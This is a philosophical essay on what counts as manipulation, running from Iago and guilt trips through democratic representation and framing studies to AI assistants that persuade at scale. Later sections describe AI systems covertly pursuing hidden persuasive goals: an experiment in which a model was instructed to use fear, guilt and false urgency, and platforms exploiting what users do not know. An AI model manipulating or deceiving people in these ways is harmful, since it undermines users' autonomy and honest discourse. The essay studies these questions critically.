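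Many philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as well as people once feared. A cinema would flash "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience would buy Coke without having thought about it. The account has trouble explaining guilt trips. A mother who reminds her son of all her sacrifices doesn't bypass his reason, since he may lie awake thinking about what he owes her. Widening the account to cover every influence that is not rational would, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, include asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what he is about to do. That request works largely through feeling, and hardly anyone would condemn it.

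On Noggle's trickery account, a manipulator makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that apply to them. This fits Shakespeare's Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs and a jealousy that the facts do not warrant. It does not fit a teenager who nags her father for a new phone until he gives in, because he knows exactly what she is doing and everything she says about her old phone may be true.

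The view that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion easily covers a nagging teenager. It also easily covers a doctor who gets a patient to take a drug she isn't convinced she needs by making it clear that he will be upset if she refuses. But trickery like Iago's can succeed without pressure, and most defenders of this view claim only that pressure is one kind of manipulation.

*Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) tries to explain what the two kinds of manipulation have in common. In Noggle's latest version, both work by inducing a mistake. Othello's mistake is a faulty belief, and the father's is to act against his own better judgement. But the patient may have made no mistake, because staying on good terms with her doctor could be worth taking a harmless pill.

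Political theorists have paid more attention to concealment. In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), Robert Goodin asked whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the presumed will of the people subject to it. Gregory Whitfield has since defined manipulation as an intentional attempt to make someone want or do something other than what the manipulator takes her will to be, by methods that obscure his intentions and let him deny them. Both accounts concern what the influencer hides, whereas Colburn's test of hidden causes concerns what the influenced person does not know.

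Both fit a company that secretly pays for a "citizens' group" to oppose a tax on its products, but neither fits teenagers who press a friend to smoke, because the friend can see what they want. Whitfield argues that plausible deniability is enough, but the teenagers seem to have nothing they could plausibly deny.

### Whose will, and whose norms?

Goodin's and Whitfield's definitions both refer to what the target wants, so both still depend on comparing preferences. They need this condition, because otherwise luring a friend to her own surprise party would count as manipulating her. Whitfield's baseline is unusual because it is the manipulator's own opinion of what the target wants. That may be fairly easy to establish if, for example, a campaign's private polling records it. But a national campaign reaches supporters as well as opponents, so on either definition the same deceptive advertisement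 could manipulate one neighbour and not the other.

The trickery account does not refer to what people wanted before, but it requires a choice about which norms determine whether a state is faulty. In 1996 Noggle chose the influencer's norms, so a manipulator tries to put others into a state that he himself regards as faulty. Other philosophers use the correct norms, whatever the influencer thinks.

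Suppose Martin makes a television advertisement in which a grieving family sells its farm to pay an inheritance tax. He thinks viewers should fear the tax. Rosa thinks the fear is out of all proportion, because the tax affects very few farms. The advertisement is manipulation by Rosa's norms but not by Martin's.

If manipulation is judged by the influencer's own norms, Rosa and Martin can agree on a verdict without agreeing about the tax, since they only have to find out whether he is sincere. But this standard would never count a sincere fanatic as a manipulator, and it would count a press officer who makes accurate films about floods for a climate campaign while privately thinking that the public worries too much. Judging by the correct norms would avoid both results, but it requires knowing how much fear an inheritance tax warrants.

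Desires are harder still to assess. One test is whether a desire fits what the person thinks worth wanting. This test explains what went wrong with the father, who did not think the phone worth buying. But the man whose teachers trained him to want his party's victory would pass it, so a critic would have to judge his values as well.

### Suitable reasons and honesty

The political theorists Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea try to identify manipulation by looking at the influencer's honesty, without relying on a theory of how people ought to reason. They set two conditions for non-manipulative influence.

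1. *Suitable reasons.* The reasons that the influencer gives for a claim are ones that she herself regards as reasons to accept it, even if she has other reasons not to. If she wants someone to choose an option, the claim must also be something she regards as a reason to choose it.
2. *Testimonial honesty.* She intends to provide relevant and truthful information, and she does not hide information that bears on her intentions.

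Influence is manipulative exactly when it fails at least one of the two conditions. It can meet both even if the reasons offered are bad. A woman who recommends a vaccine because none of her vaccinated friends has caught the disease is arguing badly, but she is not manipulating anyone if she finds the argument convincing. A politician who cites a cold winter as evidence against global warming, knowing that one winter shows nothing, fails the first condition. A company that advertises junk food as nutritious, knowing that it is not, fails the second.

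Emotional or social influence can meet both conditions. Britain's tax office sent people with overdue bills a letter saying, truthfully, that nine out of ten taxpayers pay on time, and this raised the payment rate by 4.5%. Dowding and Oprea think the letter may well meet the conditions, provided that the officials responsible believed other people's conduct was a reason to pay.

All of these are examples of *communicative* influence, in which the target can see that someone is offering reasons. *Situational* influence changes the setting. Planners plant trees closer together at a sharp bend so that drivers slow down, and candidates listed first on a ballot gain votes from people who know little about any of them. Dowding and Oprea regard situational influence as generally manipulative because nobody discloses a reason. An explanation can change this, as when Singapore writes to its citizens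 and permanent residents over 21 about the rule that makes them organ donors unless they opt out.

Dowding and Oprea do not treat all undisclosed influence as equally bad. To judge how manipulative it is, they imagine the honest statement that the influencer could have made. A cafeteria would say that it puts salads at eye level because people tend to take what they see there, and it wants them to eat better. A supermarket might have to admit that it sells its eye-level shelves to the highest bidder. The more embarrassing the statement would be, the more manipulative the influence is. They also ask whether the people influenced would feel manipulated if they heard the statement.

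Embarrassment is an unreliable measure, because a party that has redrawn the electoral map in its own favour may be proud of it. Asking how people would feel raises the same difficulties as endorsement, since customers who have come to love a product may forgive the way a company sold it to them. A similar problem arises when Dowding and Oprea ask whether a manipulative policy is justified. They would let citizens decide how much autonomy to trade for welfare, and expect the median voter in Sweden to choose differently from the median voter in the United States. This is a reasonable way to respect both countries, but schools and governments also helped to form those voters' views about autonomy.

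### Indifference to reasons

Manipulators do not always hide what they are doing. Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that they share carelessness. They want a certain effect and do not care whether their method shows the other person any reason for it. This account covers both Iago and the nagging teenager without requiring either to hide anything.

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk uses the word "indifference" instead of "careless", which misleadingly suggests laziness when many manipulators plan meticulously. One of his examples is people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not be trying to make anyone believe a falsehood, but they also did not choose the story to give anyone a reason to believe it.

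Klenk's account has more trouble with harmless salesmanship. Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, imagines someone who makes a house smell of fresh pine before a viewing because buyers then tend to overvalue it. The seller is indifferent to whether the smell is a reason to pay more, so Klenk's account counts this as manipulation. Cohen agrees, but thinks the seller has done nothing illegitimate, since the buyers can see what the house is actually like.

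Cohen also discusses tranquillisers that a company makes blue because people associate blue with calm. The pills have to be some colour. If the company explained the thinking behind the pills' colour, size, name and packaging, the leaflet would be far too long and would probably confuse people. This is also a difficulty for Dowding and Oprea, because they rely on disclosure to make situational influence acceptable.

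### Habits, anthems and jingles

Much of the influence people accept in ordinary life works without argument. Parents teach a two-year-old to share by praising her whenever she does, long before she could follow an argument for it. A school has its pupils sing the national anthem each morning, and after some years most of them feel something when they hear it. A soap company sets an accurate description of its soap to a cheerful tune. As Cohen explains, people who like the tune come to like the product by association, and may then form beliefs about it that the description does not support.

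All three cases seem manipulative on the bypassing account. A defender could say that a two-year-old has little capacity for reasoning to bypass, but then her parents could train her in anything they liked without manipulating her. All three are also manipulative to some degree under Dowding and Oprea's conditions, though their disclosure test distinguishes between the cases. The parents would be happy to explain themselves to their daughter when she is older. The soap company might be slightly embarrassed. An education minister would have to say that children sing the anthem before they are old enough to ask whether the country deserves it, and ministers would probably disagree about whether that is embarrassing.

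On Klenk's account, whether influence is manipulative depends on what the influencers care about. Parents who praise sharing may want their daughter to notice other children's disappointment, which is a reason to share. The soap company presumably chose the tune for its effect on sales.

Suppose two families each praise their two-year-old daughter when she does what they want and frown when she does not. One girl learns to share her toys, and the other learns to throw stones at the people across the river. Both sets of parents are sincere and would gladly explain what they are doing and why. Almost everyone would judge the two upbringings differently, even though the means are the same.

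A defender of means tests can answer that both families are manipulating their daughters, but only one is justified. Many philosophers would be comfortable with this, since most of them do not think manipulation is wrong by definition. Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is never wrong as such, only when it infringes some independent right.

These positions are consistent, but they only postpone the baseline problem. Somebody still has to explain why sharing toys justifies the method and throwing stones does not, and the answer will be about what the girls have come to want or how those wants affect other people. A critic who showed only that anthems influence people without argument would not yet have shown that the school did anything wrong.

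### Systems with no clear intentions

Most of these accounts depend on what the influencer believes, intends or cares about, which makes them difficult to apply to software. A researcher can tell a chatbot to argue for a policy with one person and against it with the next, and it is hard to say which set of reasons the chatbot itself regards as suitable.

In an early answer to this question, Carroll and colleagues (2023) proposed that a system manipulates if it acts *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. The "as if" means that we can apply the definition without settling whether the system has a mind. But it also creates a problem, as they acknowledge, because any behaviour fits some goal. If a system does $x$, one can always describe it as pursuing a goal $f$ with $f(x) = 1$ and $f(y) = 0$ for every other action $y$ it might have taken.

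They suggest counting only goals that describe the behaviour more simply than a list of the behaviour would. By this test, a recommender that is just a fixed table of responses is manipulative if it covertly influences everyone who uses it, in many different settings, because "keep people watching" sums up what it does. If it influences one person in one setting and otherwise acts at random, it probably is not manipulative.

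The covertness criterion is harder to fix. The paper defines covertness by how aware people are of the specific ways a system is trying to change them, and few users of any recommender system know what those ways are. Carroll and colleagues used a program that teaches mathematics as a counterexample to a stricter definition, but it might count as covert under their own. A pupil knows that the program is teaching her, but she probably doesn't know why it chose the next exercise.

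*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) soon took up the "as if" definition in a proposal to clarify the law's terms. Later work has looked for other sources of intention, or for a substitute. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intention to a system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or, as in negligence law, its foreseeable effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia's 2026 revision adds that manipulation may not require intention, that software may only do something resembling manipulation, and that a designer may be at fault for not taking enough care.

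Foreseeability helps decide whom to blame, but not whether anyone did anything wrong. The makers of a reading app, for example, can foresee that it will give children a love of books. Klenk's account does better, because an algorithm that keeps whichever page designs hold people's attention selects for that effect regardless of reasons, whether or not anyone at the company has thought about it.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind avoid most of these questions by counting tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* lists eight, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use such tactics. Others talked to a version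 that also had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive and was not instructed to use the tactics. A control group read information cards.

In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one of the tactics, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed people's opinions more often than the cards did, but did not differ significantly from each other. The tactics seemed to help on some measures in the finance and health experiments. However, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views and behaviour.

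A count of tactics is therefore a poor measure of how much a system influences people. The count also depends heavily on which tactics are listed. More than 90% of the second version's replies contained none of the eight tactics, yet the model was concealing its goal throughout. By Dowding and Oprea's honesty condition, it was manipulating everyone it talked to.

### Accurate, reasoned and one-sided

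The control group's cards were also one-sided. On policy, each participant saw six cards, all arguing in the same direction. This was sensible for an experiment meant to measure what an AI conversation adds, but it means the study's standard for ordinary influence was a slanted selection of arguments.

Suppose the assistant in the invented case is entirely honest. The company's staff sincerely favour the policy. The assistant tells its users this, says it is about to give one side of the argument, and then gives true and relevant reasons that the staff find convincing. It links to the opponents' case, but hardly anyone opens the link. It does this once for each of 30 million people and never raises the subject again.

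Nothing in this case bypasses reason, pressures anyone, hides an intention or creates a false belief. Dowding and Oprea require relevant information, but not full disclosure. One could read that requirement strictly enough to count the assistant as manipulative because it only links to the other side's arguments, but most election leaflets would then be manipulative too.

Noggle's norms might support an objection, because they cover attention as well as belief. A person fails to meet the norm for attention if she gives too much of it to something less relevant, and a country that has just heard a great deal about one side of a question may be giving that side too much attention. But to make this objection, a critic would have to say how much attention each side deserves.

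On Klenk's account, whether the company is manipulating its users depends on why it chose to argue honestly. A company that knew factual claims were persuasive might use accurate arguments only because they work, and would have used a jingle if jingles worked better. That company is indifferent to reasons, so it counts as manipulating its users. A second company that sent the same words to the same people because it wanted them to see the reasons would not be manipulating them. The distinction may matter when we judge the two companies, but public opinion would move just as far in either case.

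Nobody would mind if a pensioner pushed the same text through her neighbours' doors. The assistant is troubling because it reaches 30 million people and its opponents have nothing comparable. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side and a typical voter takes in six of the twenty. Before the campaign she heard three from each side, and now she hears five for the policy and one against. All six are sound and honestly made. A critic who thinks the voter is now worse informed has to say which mixture she ought to have heard. It could be equal numbers, the mixture that reached her before, or one that reflects how strong the arguments are. The critic could read every message the assistant sent and still not know which of these is right.

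## If politics forms political preferences, can a public be manipulated?

Election campaigns are supposed to change the mixture of arguments that voters hear. This is harmless on the usual picture of democracy, because voters start out with their own preferences. They elect people who share those preferences, and their representatives respond to them or lose office. Manipulation reverses this order, so that politicians decide what to do and then get the public to want it. *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), a Democracy Paradox interview with the political theorist, includes a warning from Fishkin, who runs the deliberative polls. He fears that elites can use professional persuasion to create opinions and then cite those opinions as their mandate.

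Disch replied that this is only the harmful form of something normal. She thinks politicians and campaigners always help to form what the public wants, and that democracy would work badly if they didn't. If she is right, a critic can't prove manipulation just by showing that politicians shaped public preferences instead of responding to them.

### Frames and borrowed opinions

Many voters have no settled preference for a representative to respond to. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley 1997), participants watched one of two television news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. People who saw the free-speech story were more willing to tolerate the Klan. Researchers call this kind of selective emphasis a *frame*. Both stories could be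 accurate, so checking the facts would not show which group had expressed its real preference.

Older surveys found that most people knew little about politics, and some political scientists concluded that representation was a fraud because there were no opinions to represent. Disch disagrees in a Czech interview, *Reprezentace je narativ, nikoliv fakt* (Disch, Broučková and Bíba 2025). She says newer research shows that people can vote in an informed way by following public figures they respect, and she does not regard this as cheating. But a voter who needs trusted leaders to form an opinion is also vulnerable to manipulation by them. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, Disch (2011) attributes this apparent dilemma to what scholars expect of democracy rather than to a defect in mass politics.

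### The constituency paradox

Disch illustrates her argument with unleaded petrol. In the 1970s, Americans did not ordinarily think about the lead in their petrol. Other people thought about it for them and got them to accept paying more for unleaded.

1. A representative claims to act for a group with a shared interest, such as people who want unleaded petrol.
2. The group may not exist politically until somebody tells its members what they have in common. Research that Disch cites found that political groups take shape and define their interests in response to proposals from the top down.
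3. The representative has therefore helped to create the interest she claims to serve. Disch (2012), in *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*, gives this situation the name in her title.
4. An interest that representatives helped to create is not an independent standard for judging them, any more than the foreman's approval was for judging the factory.

Disch does not conclude from this that representation is a sham. She thinks people reasonably want both control over their representatives and creativity from them. A delegate who only carried out existing wishes would not have removed lead from petrol. She also argues that large numbers of people rarely organise themselves, and that the wealthiest are the most likely to do so, when they feel their property is under threat. A rule that politicians must wait for unprompted demands would therefore favour the wealthiest.

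This is a good argument against such a rule. It shows that a democracy needs some influence from above, though much of the actual influence could still be bad.

Disch thinks worries about manipulation are exaggerated, partly because people overestimate the manipulators' power. Political messages often fail to have their intended effect because they compete with many others and people interpret them according to their own priorities or party. In *Making Constituencies* (Disch 2021), she argues that a greater danger to American democracy is the widespread picture of a country sorted into two fixed camps. Partisans use that picture to rally their supporters, and it discourages the unexpected alliances that she thinks democracy needs.

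Disch does call some cases manipulation. On her account, the American and British governments had already decided to invade Iraq when they staged an investigation to make the war look legitimate. She thinks this pretence was worse than simply lying. She also counts faked recordings of politicians as manipulation. Both examples concern the means of persuasion, and both would also be manipulation under Dowding and Oprea's honesty condition. But Disch adds that the pretence about Iraq made the public agree to something it might not have thought worth the money or the lives. That compares public opinion with what it would have been without the pretence, so her account relies on a baseline when the case is serious enough.

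Disch is less sure what to say about the false belief that Donald Trump won the 2020 election. She told her Czech interviewers that people believe it because they identify with him, not because anyone gave them evidence. If so, there may be no evidence for a correction to rebut, and she does not know whether "manipulation" is the right word. This is an awkward gap in a theory that relies on competing messages, because those messages are least likely to reach these people.

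Disch replaces the usual standard with *reflexivity*, which she applies to a whole political system rather than to one politician and his voters. Roughly, a system is more democratic the more it brings out people's objections to what representatives do in their name, including objections that nobody has yet put into words. By this standard, a system with many open disputes, even if politicians started most of them, does better than one whose policies match the opinion polls perfectly but where nobody has the means to complain.

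### Education or manipulation?

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge tried to keep a standard for individual politicians as well. Her *Rethinking Representation* (2003) distinguishes traditional "promissory" representation, in which politicians keep the promises they made at the last election, from newer kinds. In one of these, "anticipatory" representation, a politician tries to please voters as they will be at the next election, which gives her a reason to spend the years in between changing what they want.

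Mansbridge calls such influence education if it works through arguments on the merits and serves the voters' interests, and manipulation if it leads them against their interests, for example by deception. By this standard, the campaign for unleaded petrol is education, since lead damages children's brains and campaigners could say so, but the staged investigation before the Iraq war is not.

The case of a town that has to choose between a stadium and a library is harder. Suppose the mayor uses true and relevant arguments to turn a majority for the library into a majority for the stadium. To call this education, we have to know that the stadium is in the town's interests. Mansbridge understands interests as enlightened preferences, which adds hindsight to the informed baseline but has the same problem with influences that change values. If the mayor has made people care more about sport and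 less about reading, they may be delighted with the stadium in hindsight because he changed their values.

*Constituency Deliberation* (2015) describes deliberative theories of democracy as trying to get round the constituency paradox by singling out the representatives who educate their constituents. The attempt works best where people's interests are fairly independent of what anyone tells them, as with avoiding lead poisoning. Besides judging individual politicians, Mansbridge proposes *systemic* criteria for the newer kinds of representation, which brings her closer to Disch than the word "education" suggests.

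### Leadership and propaganda

If representatives create the groups they speak for, a successful propagandist could look like an outstanding representative. A minister might invent a domestic enemy, persuade most of the country that it is under attack, and then act on the public's demand for protection. Like the petrol campaigners, he would have mobilised a constituency that did not exist before.

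In *Lisa Jane Disch*, a generally admiring review of the book, Rubinelli (2023) asks how far the constructivist view can go. Disch seems to hold in some passages that representation creates constituencies outright, and in others that it activates identities people already have. The first reading makes it hard to explain why some conflicts mobilise some people but not others. It also leaves no standard for judging representation good or bad, although Disch plainly thinks that some ways of dividing the public harm democracy.

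Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* helps with part of this by distinguishing representing someone from representing them *as* something. A lawyer represents her client in court, and she also represents him *as* an innocent bystander. The first relation has two terms, and the second adds a third, the description. A party for the elderly likewise describes old people as having certain interests. The party may have invented that description, but old people exist independently of it, and if none of them votes for the party, it has failed to represent them. Fossen concludes that a duty to respond to the represented is compatible with constructivism.

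So the minister created his constituency in only one sense. The citizens existed before he frightened them, and so did the facts about whether anybody was attacking them. A critic doesn't need to know what they wanted beforehand to say that he described their situation falsely. Fossen's distinction is less useful if the description concerns values. A leader who tells people that they are a proud nation of savers may be wrong at first but right by the end of the year, because they liked the description and began to save.

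The usual response to this problem is to ask whether anyone could challenge the people who formed the preferences, rather than where the preferences came from. Ballacci, in *Constructivist Representation and Democracy*, thinks constructivism has reached a "normative deadlock", since it seems to confirm the elitist claim that voters' preferences cannot be understood apart from elites' manoeuvres. He reports that some theorists respond by judging a system on the opportunities it gives civil society to challenge those in power. The petrol campaigners would pass this test, but the minister would fail it if he had closed the newspapers that doubted him.

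This standard does not follow from the claim that politics forms preferences. It also requires the premise that people ought to be able to object, which a public whose rulers had trained it to love obedience might reject. Disch can defend that premise, as anyone who picks a baseline must. One advantage of the standard is that Rosa and Martin, who disagree about the inheritance tax, could both accept it. A critic who uses it also doesn't have to say how many arguments on each side a voter ought to have heard, provided that each side had a real chance to be heard.

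### Do rival frames cancel out?

Disch's optimism rests partly on the empirical claim that people who hear many messages think more deeply and reach better answers than people who hear only one. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested something close to this in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They asked adults and students about limits on urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Some participants saw frames from only one side, and others saw various combinations from both sides. The researchers had already tested which frames people found persuasive and classed each as strong or weak.

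Competition between frames changed their influence but did not remove it. Strong frames on opposite sides tended to offset each other, while a strong frame usually prevailed over a weak one, even if participants saw the weak one more often. Overall, the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it.

These results should reassure anyone who fears that the side with the most money can win by repeating a weak slogan. But "strong" here means persuasive, not necessarily accurate. A frightening rumour can be a stronger frame than a careful account of pension costs. Even if a truth and a lie cancel exactly, the public gains nothing from the truth, because its opinion ends up roughly where it would have been had it heard neither.

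The timing of messages also matters. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that competing messages neutralised one another when people received them together. When the messages were days or weeks apart, most people gave too much weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded, though people who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it. Suppose each side's message moves a voter 8 points and the effect halves every week. If she hears the case for a tax three weeks before the case against it, only 1 point of the first effect remains when she hears the second, and she ends up 7 points against the tax even though both sides had the same airtime.

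Conversation can supply the perspective a frame leaves out if the participants hold different views. *Framing and Deliberation* (Druckman and Nelson 2003) found that discussion among people with conflicting perspectives eliminated the effect of a frame, while discussion among people who shared a perspective left it in place.

### A few models for a whole country

Disch's theory already covers influences outside government. Gordon's summary of her book, *Lisa Jane Disch, "Making Constituencies"*, lists media outlets and social movements among the "representatives" that create the groups they speak for. An AI assistant does not usually claim to speak for anybody, but it often portrays groups in Fossen's sense. A farmer who asks it what farmers think of a new water rule gets a description of people like her, and she may adjust her own view to match. Farmers can vote out a party that describes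 them badly, but they have no similar power over the assistant.

Disch pointed out in the 2022 interview that social media had made it harder for politicians to control how people understood their messages, because users clipped and reinterpreted them for one another. If people instead ask an assistant what a speech meant, interpretations from a few models may replace those of thousands of users who disagree with one another. An assistant that people consult on the morning of a vote would also have the advantage of giving the last interpretation they get before voting.

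Counting companies would be a poor way to measure how much rivalry remains. Suppose researchers put several hundred policy questions to each of $n$ assistants and had a politically mixed panel score which way every answer leaned. If the scores vary equally and the average correlation between two assistants is $\rho$, then the average lean of all of them varies as much as it would with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

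independent assistants. Five assistants with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.8 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8 they are worth about 1.2, and adding a thousand more would not bring the figure above 1.25.

The correlation is hard to interpret because assistants that all followed good evidence would also agree with one another, as five competent arithmetic teachers do. It also would not detect a lean of the same size on every question, because it only measures how answers rise and fall together. Researchers could learn more by giving the models strong new evidence against their usual answers and checking whether the answers change.

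Having only a few models is also less of a problem if each gives people both sides. An assistant that sets out the case for and against a tax in the same answer presents rival frames together, which is when Chong and Druckman found that they neutralise each other. Many people's newspapers never gave them both sides. The drawback is that one author has written both cases. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should hear opponents' arguments from those who actually believe them, not only from their own teachers. One way to test the assistant would be to have real opponents of the tax grade its version of their case.

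Researchers would need samples of real conversations, collected with users' consent, because what reaches users matters more than what a model can produce on request. They could then count how often people receive an opposing argument without asking for one, and measure how long an objection that starts elsewhere, such as in a farmers' newsletter, takes to appear in the assistants' answers. To cover objections nobody has yet put into words, testers could bring the assistants a vague grievance about the water rule and record whether they help develop it or talk the person out of it.

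A scarcity of objections would still be ambiguous, because people could be content or could have never met the other side. To help tell which, researchers could show some regular users the best case against the prevailing opinion, written by its real opponents, and show others an equally long case for it. If people still regularly encounter both sides, neither case should move them much. If the opposing case moves them 9 points and the favourable one moves them 1, the opposing case probably had not been reaching them. They might instead have heard it and forgotten it, so it would be sensible to ask them at the start what the other side's best argument is.

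## Should AI be held to a stricter standard than schools, broadcasters and advertisers?

Many people have never met the other side's best argument because of the newspaper they read or the town they grew up in, yet hardly anyone says they were manipulated. A company whose assistant favors one side can reply that newspapers have always done the same. This is the *parity argument*, which a careful defender might put as follows.

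1. Society accepts a good deal of influence on preferences from schools, broadcasters and advertisers.
2. Some AI influence has similar effects and works by similar means.
3. If two influences are alike in every way that matters morally, it is inconsistent to condemn one and accept the other.
4. So anyone who accepts the older influences cannot call this AI influence manipulation.

AI assistants often compare well with schools, broadcasters and advertisers. Using an assistant is voluntary, whereas the law requires children to attend school. People can also question an assistant or ask it for the other party's case, which they cannot do with a car advertisement or a partisan newspaper. If a critic still objects only to the assistant, its developer may reasonably suspect that she objects because it is new.

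The argument is weakest where it relies on people's acceptance of these influences. People who went to school have mostly learned to approve of schools, so their acceptance may be a product of the influence it is supposed to excuse. Acceptance also comes with conditions. Advertisers may not lie about their products, and British broadcasters have to report the news impartially, although British newspapers do not. A company that wants its AI treated like a broadcaster would therefore have to follow many rules.

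The critic still has to find a difference that would justify being stricter with AI.

### Rough equality between people

We let people mislead one another in small ways. A lawyer tells the jury that she is confident of her client's innocence, whatever she really thinks, and a car maker advertises its safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. Tarsney thinks we can tolerate this, partly because we expect it of lawyers and car makers and discount what they tell us. Tarsney's other reason is that people are roughly equal in intelligence and skill with words, which limits how much anyone can gain from carefully chosen truths, so a swindler who wants somebody's life savings usually has to lie.

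An AI system might not face that limit. Tarsney expects that future systems may mislead people very effectively without breaking any ordinary standard of honesty. People may also trust them too much to discount what they say. He says he follows his navigation app so blindly that it could easily send him past particular billboards.

The evidence for superhuman cunning is mixed so far. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems beat elite debaters but lost their lead when limited to human length and speed, though real assistants don't have those limits.

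A bigger difficulty is that advertisers and their customers have never been roughly equal. A cereal company with a team of psychologists is not the equal of a six-year-old, or of her father when he is tired after work. Tarsney's reason for tolerating small deceptions between individuals is therefore a poor reason to tolerate them from any large organisation, whether a machine or a copywriter writes the words.

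### The same lean in every conversation

Scale matters partly because individual biases tend to cancel out. Suppose 10,000 teachers each pull their pupils' opinion of a tax by a random amount, typically about 5 points one way or the other. If these pulls are independent, the average pull across the country will typically be about $5/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.05$ points. If a single tutoring system replaced all the teachers and its pull was also typically about 5 points, the average pull across the country would be about 5 points.

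The parity argument can hold for every individual without holding for the population. Each pupil may be influenced no more strongly than before, so a critic who compared one classroom with one AI conversation would find nothing to object to.

This distinguishes an assistant from teachers and neighbours, but not from a national textbook or a state broadcaster, which also repeat the same slant everywhere. However, opponents can watch a broadcaster's evening bulletin and demand a correction, whereas they cannot watch an assistant's millions of private conversations, each worded differently. Tarsney adds that rival persuaders may not balance out, because one party could gain a large advantage by getting a new system a few months before the other.

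Tarsney suggests making AI-generated content traceable, so that a reader could look up which model wrote it, what prompt it had and what it produced before anyone edited it. "Defensive" AI systems would then add missing context. He would make such systems compulsory only with very strong assurances that their training was politically neutral, for example because the feedback came from a random sample of the population. Random sampling would stop a company from picking sympathetic raters, but it would not give a neutral starting point in a country where the government had shaped the population's opinions.

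### Learning what works

Advertisers have long tested several slogans and kept the best, and television channels cancel programmes that few people watch. AI developers who train on clicks and ratings do something similar with far more trials.

Testing many more slogans may improve the best one less than one would expect. Suppose persuasiveness follows a bell curve and testing measures it perfectly. On average, the best of 20 slogans will be about 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9, so testing 500 times as many slogans roughly doubles the advantage. A system that picks a separate message for each person can do better, because it can find one that works on that person and hardly anyone else.

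It probably matters more whether anyone reviews the tactics that succeed. An advertising agency's staff read a slogan before they print it, and one of them may refuse to use a slogan that frightens widows. In automated training, a tactic can succeed without anyone knowing that it exists. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) describe two ways this can happen. A system may learn manipulative techniques from examples in its training data, or because those techniques earn good ratings from the people who judge its answers.

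But online advertisers automate their testing too. The objection is to selecting messages without human scrutiny, and a shoe shop can do that.

### Knowing what looks better than it is

Whoever influences people may also know something about them that they do not know themselves. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023), in *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, work out mathematically when such knowledge harms a platform's users.

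In their model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products at a price it chooses. Each product is good or bad. If she keeps buying a bad one, she eventually gets bad news about it, which arrives at a rate $\gamma$. But some bad products are "glossy", meaning that an attractive appearance or a delayed cost hides the bad news for a while. The gloss wears off at a rate $\rho$. The average time it takes her to find out is therefore

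$$T_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{\gamma}, \qquad T_{\text{glossy}} = \frac{1}{\rho} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

Suppose bad news about a product takes an average of a week to reach her once nothing hides it. If gloss hides it for an average of half a week, she finds out after a week and a half on average, and if gloss hides it for an average of a year, she finds out after 53 weeks.

In this model, only bad products are glossy. Before AI, neither the platform nor the user can tell which products are glossy. With AI, the platform can tell from data on similar customers, while the user behaves as if nothing had changed. The platform can therefore identify some of the bad products for certain. If half of all products are good and half of the bad ones are glossy, leaving out the glossy ones raises the share of good products among those remaining from a half to two thirds.

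The platform can use this knowledge to steer her towards better products or to sell her glossy ones. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that users end up better off than they were before AI if gloss wears off quickly enough, and worse off if it lasts long enough. The platform's profits rise in both cases. When gloss is long-lasting, a wider range of products makes users worse off still, because the platform has more glossy products to choose from.

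The baseline here is the same platform with the same products and profit motive, but without the extra knowledge. This answers the parity argument well, because a shopkeeper and a platform might make a customer the same offer in the same words when only the platform knows that the product will disappoint her in a year. The harm also depends on her not realising what the platform knows. If she did realise, she could treat the offer as a warning, as jurors presumably do with a lawyer's confidence.

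The model is theoretical, and it assumes that each product has a quality the user will eventually discover. This assumption fits household appliances better than tax policy. A tax cut whose costs come ten years later might count as glossy, but voters would disagree about whether it was a bad product.

### Tightening the rules for everyone

Each of these differences separates AI from only some accepted influences. A supermarket with twenty years of loyalty-card records may know which offers a customer will regret. A campaign that sends every voter a different private message is as hard to answer as a chatbot. So the parity argument can also support stricter rules for advertisers and campaigns, because if these practices are wrong when an AI company adopts them, they are also wrong when a supermarket or a campaign does.

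This conclusion is more consistent than a rule for AI alone. Tarsney's stricter standard applies to AI-generated content, so it would cover a misleading leaflet that a chatbot wrote for a campaign but not an identical leaflet that a volunteer wrote, even though both would mislead voters equally.

The best defence of a special rule for AI is that it may impose fewer burdens than the same rule for people, even if the wrong is the same. Tarsney quotes three reasons from Owain Evans and colleagues: AI systems could probably meet higher standards more consistently than people can, monitoring them takes fewer resources, and protecting an AI system's right to lie may matter less than protecting a person's. Stopping every exaggeration in ordinary conversation among people would require intolerable surveillance.

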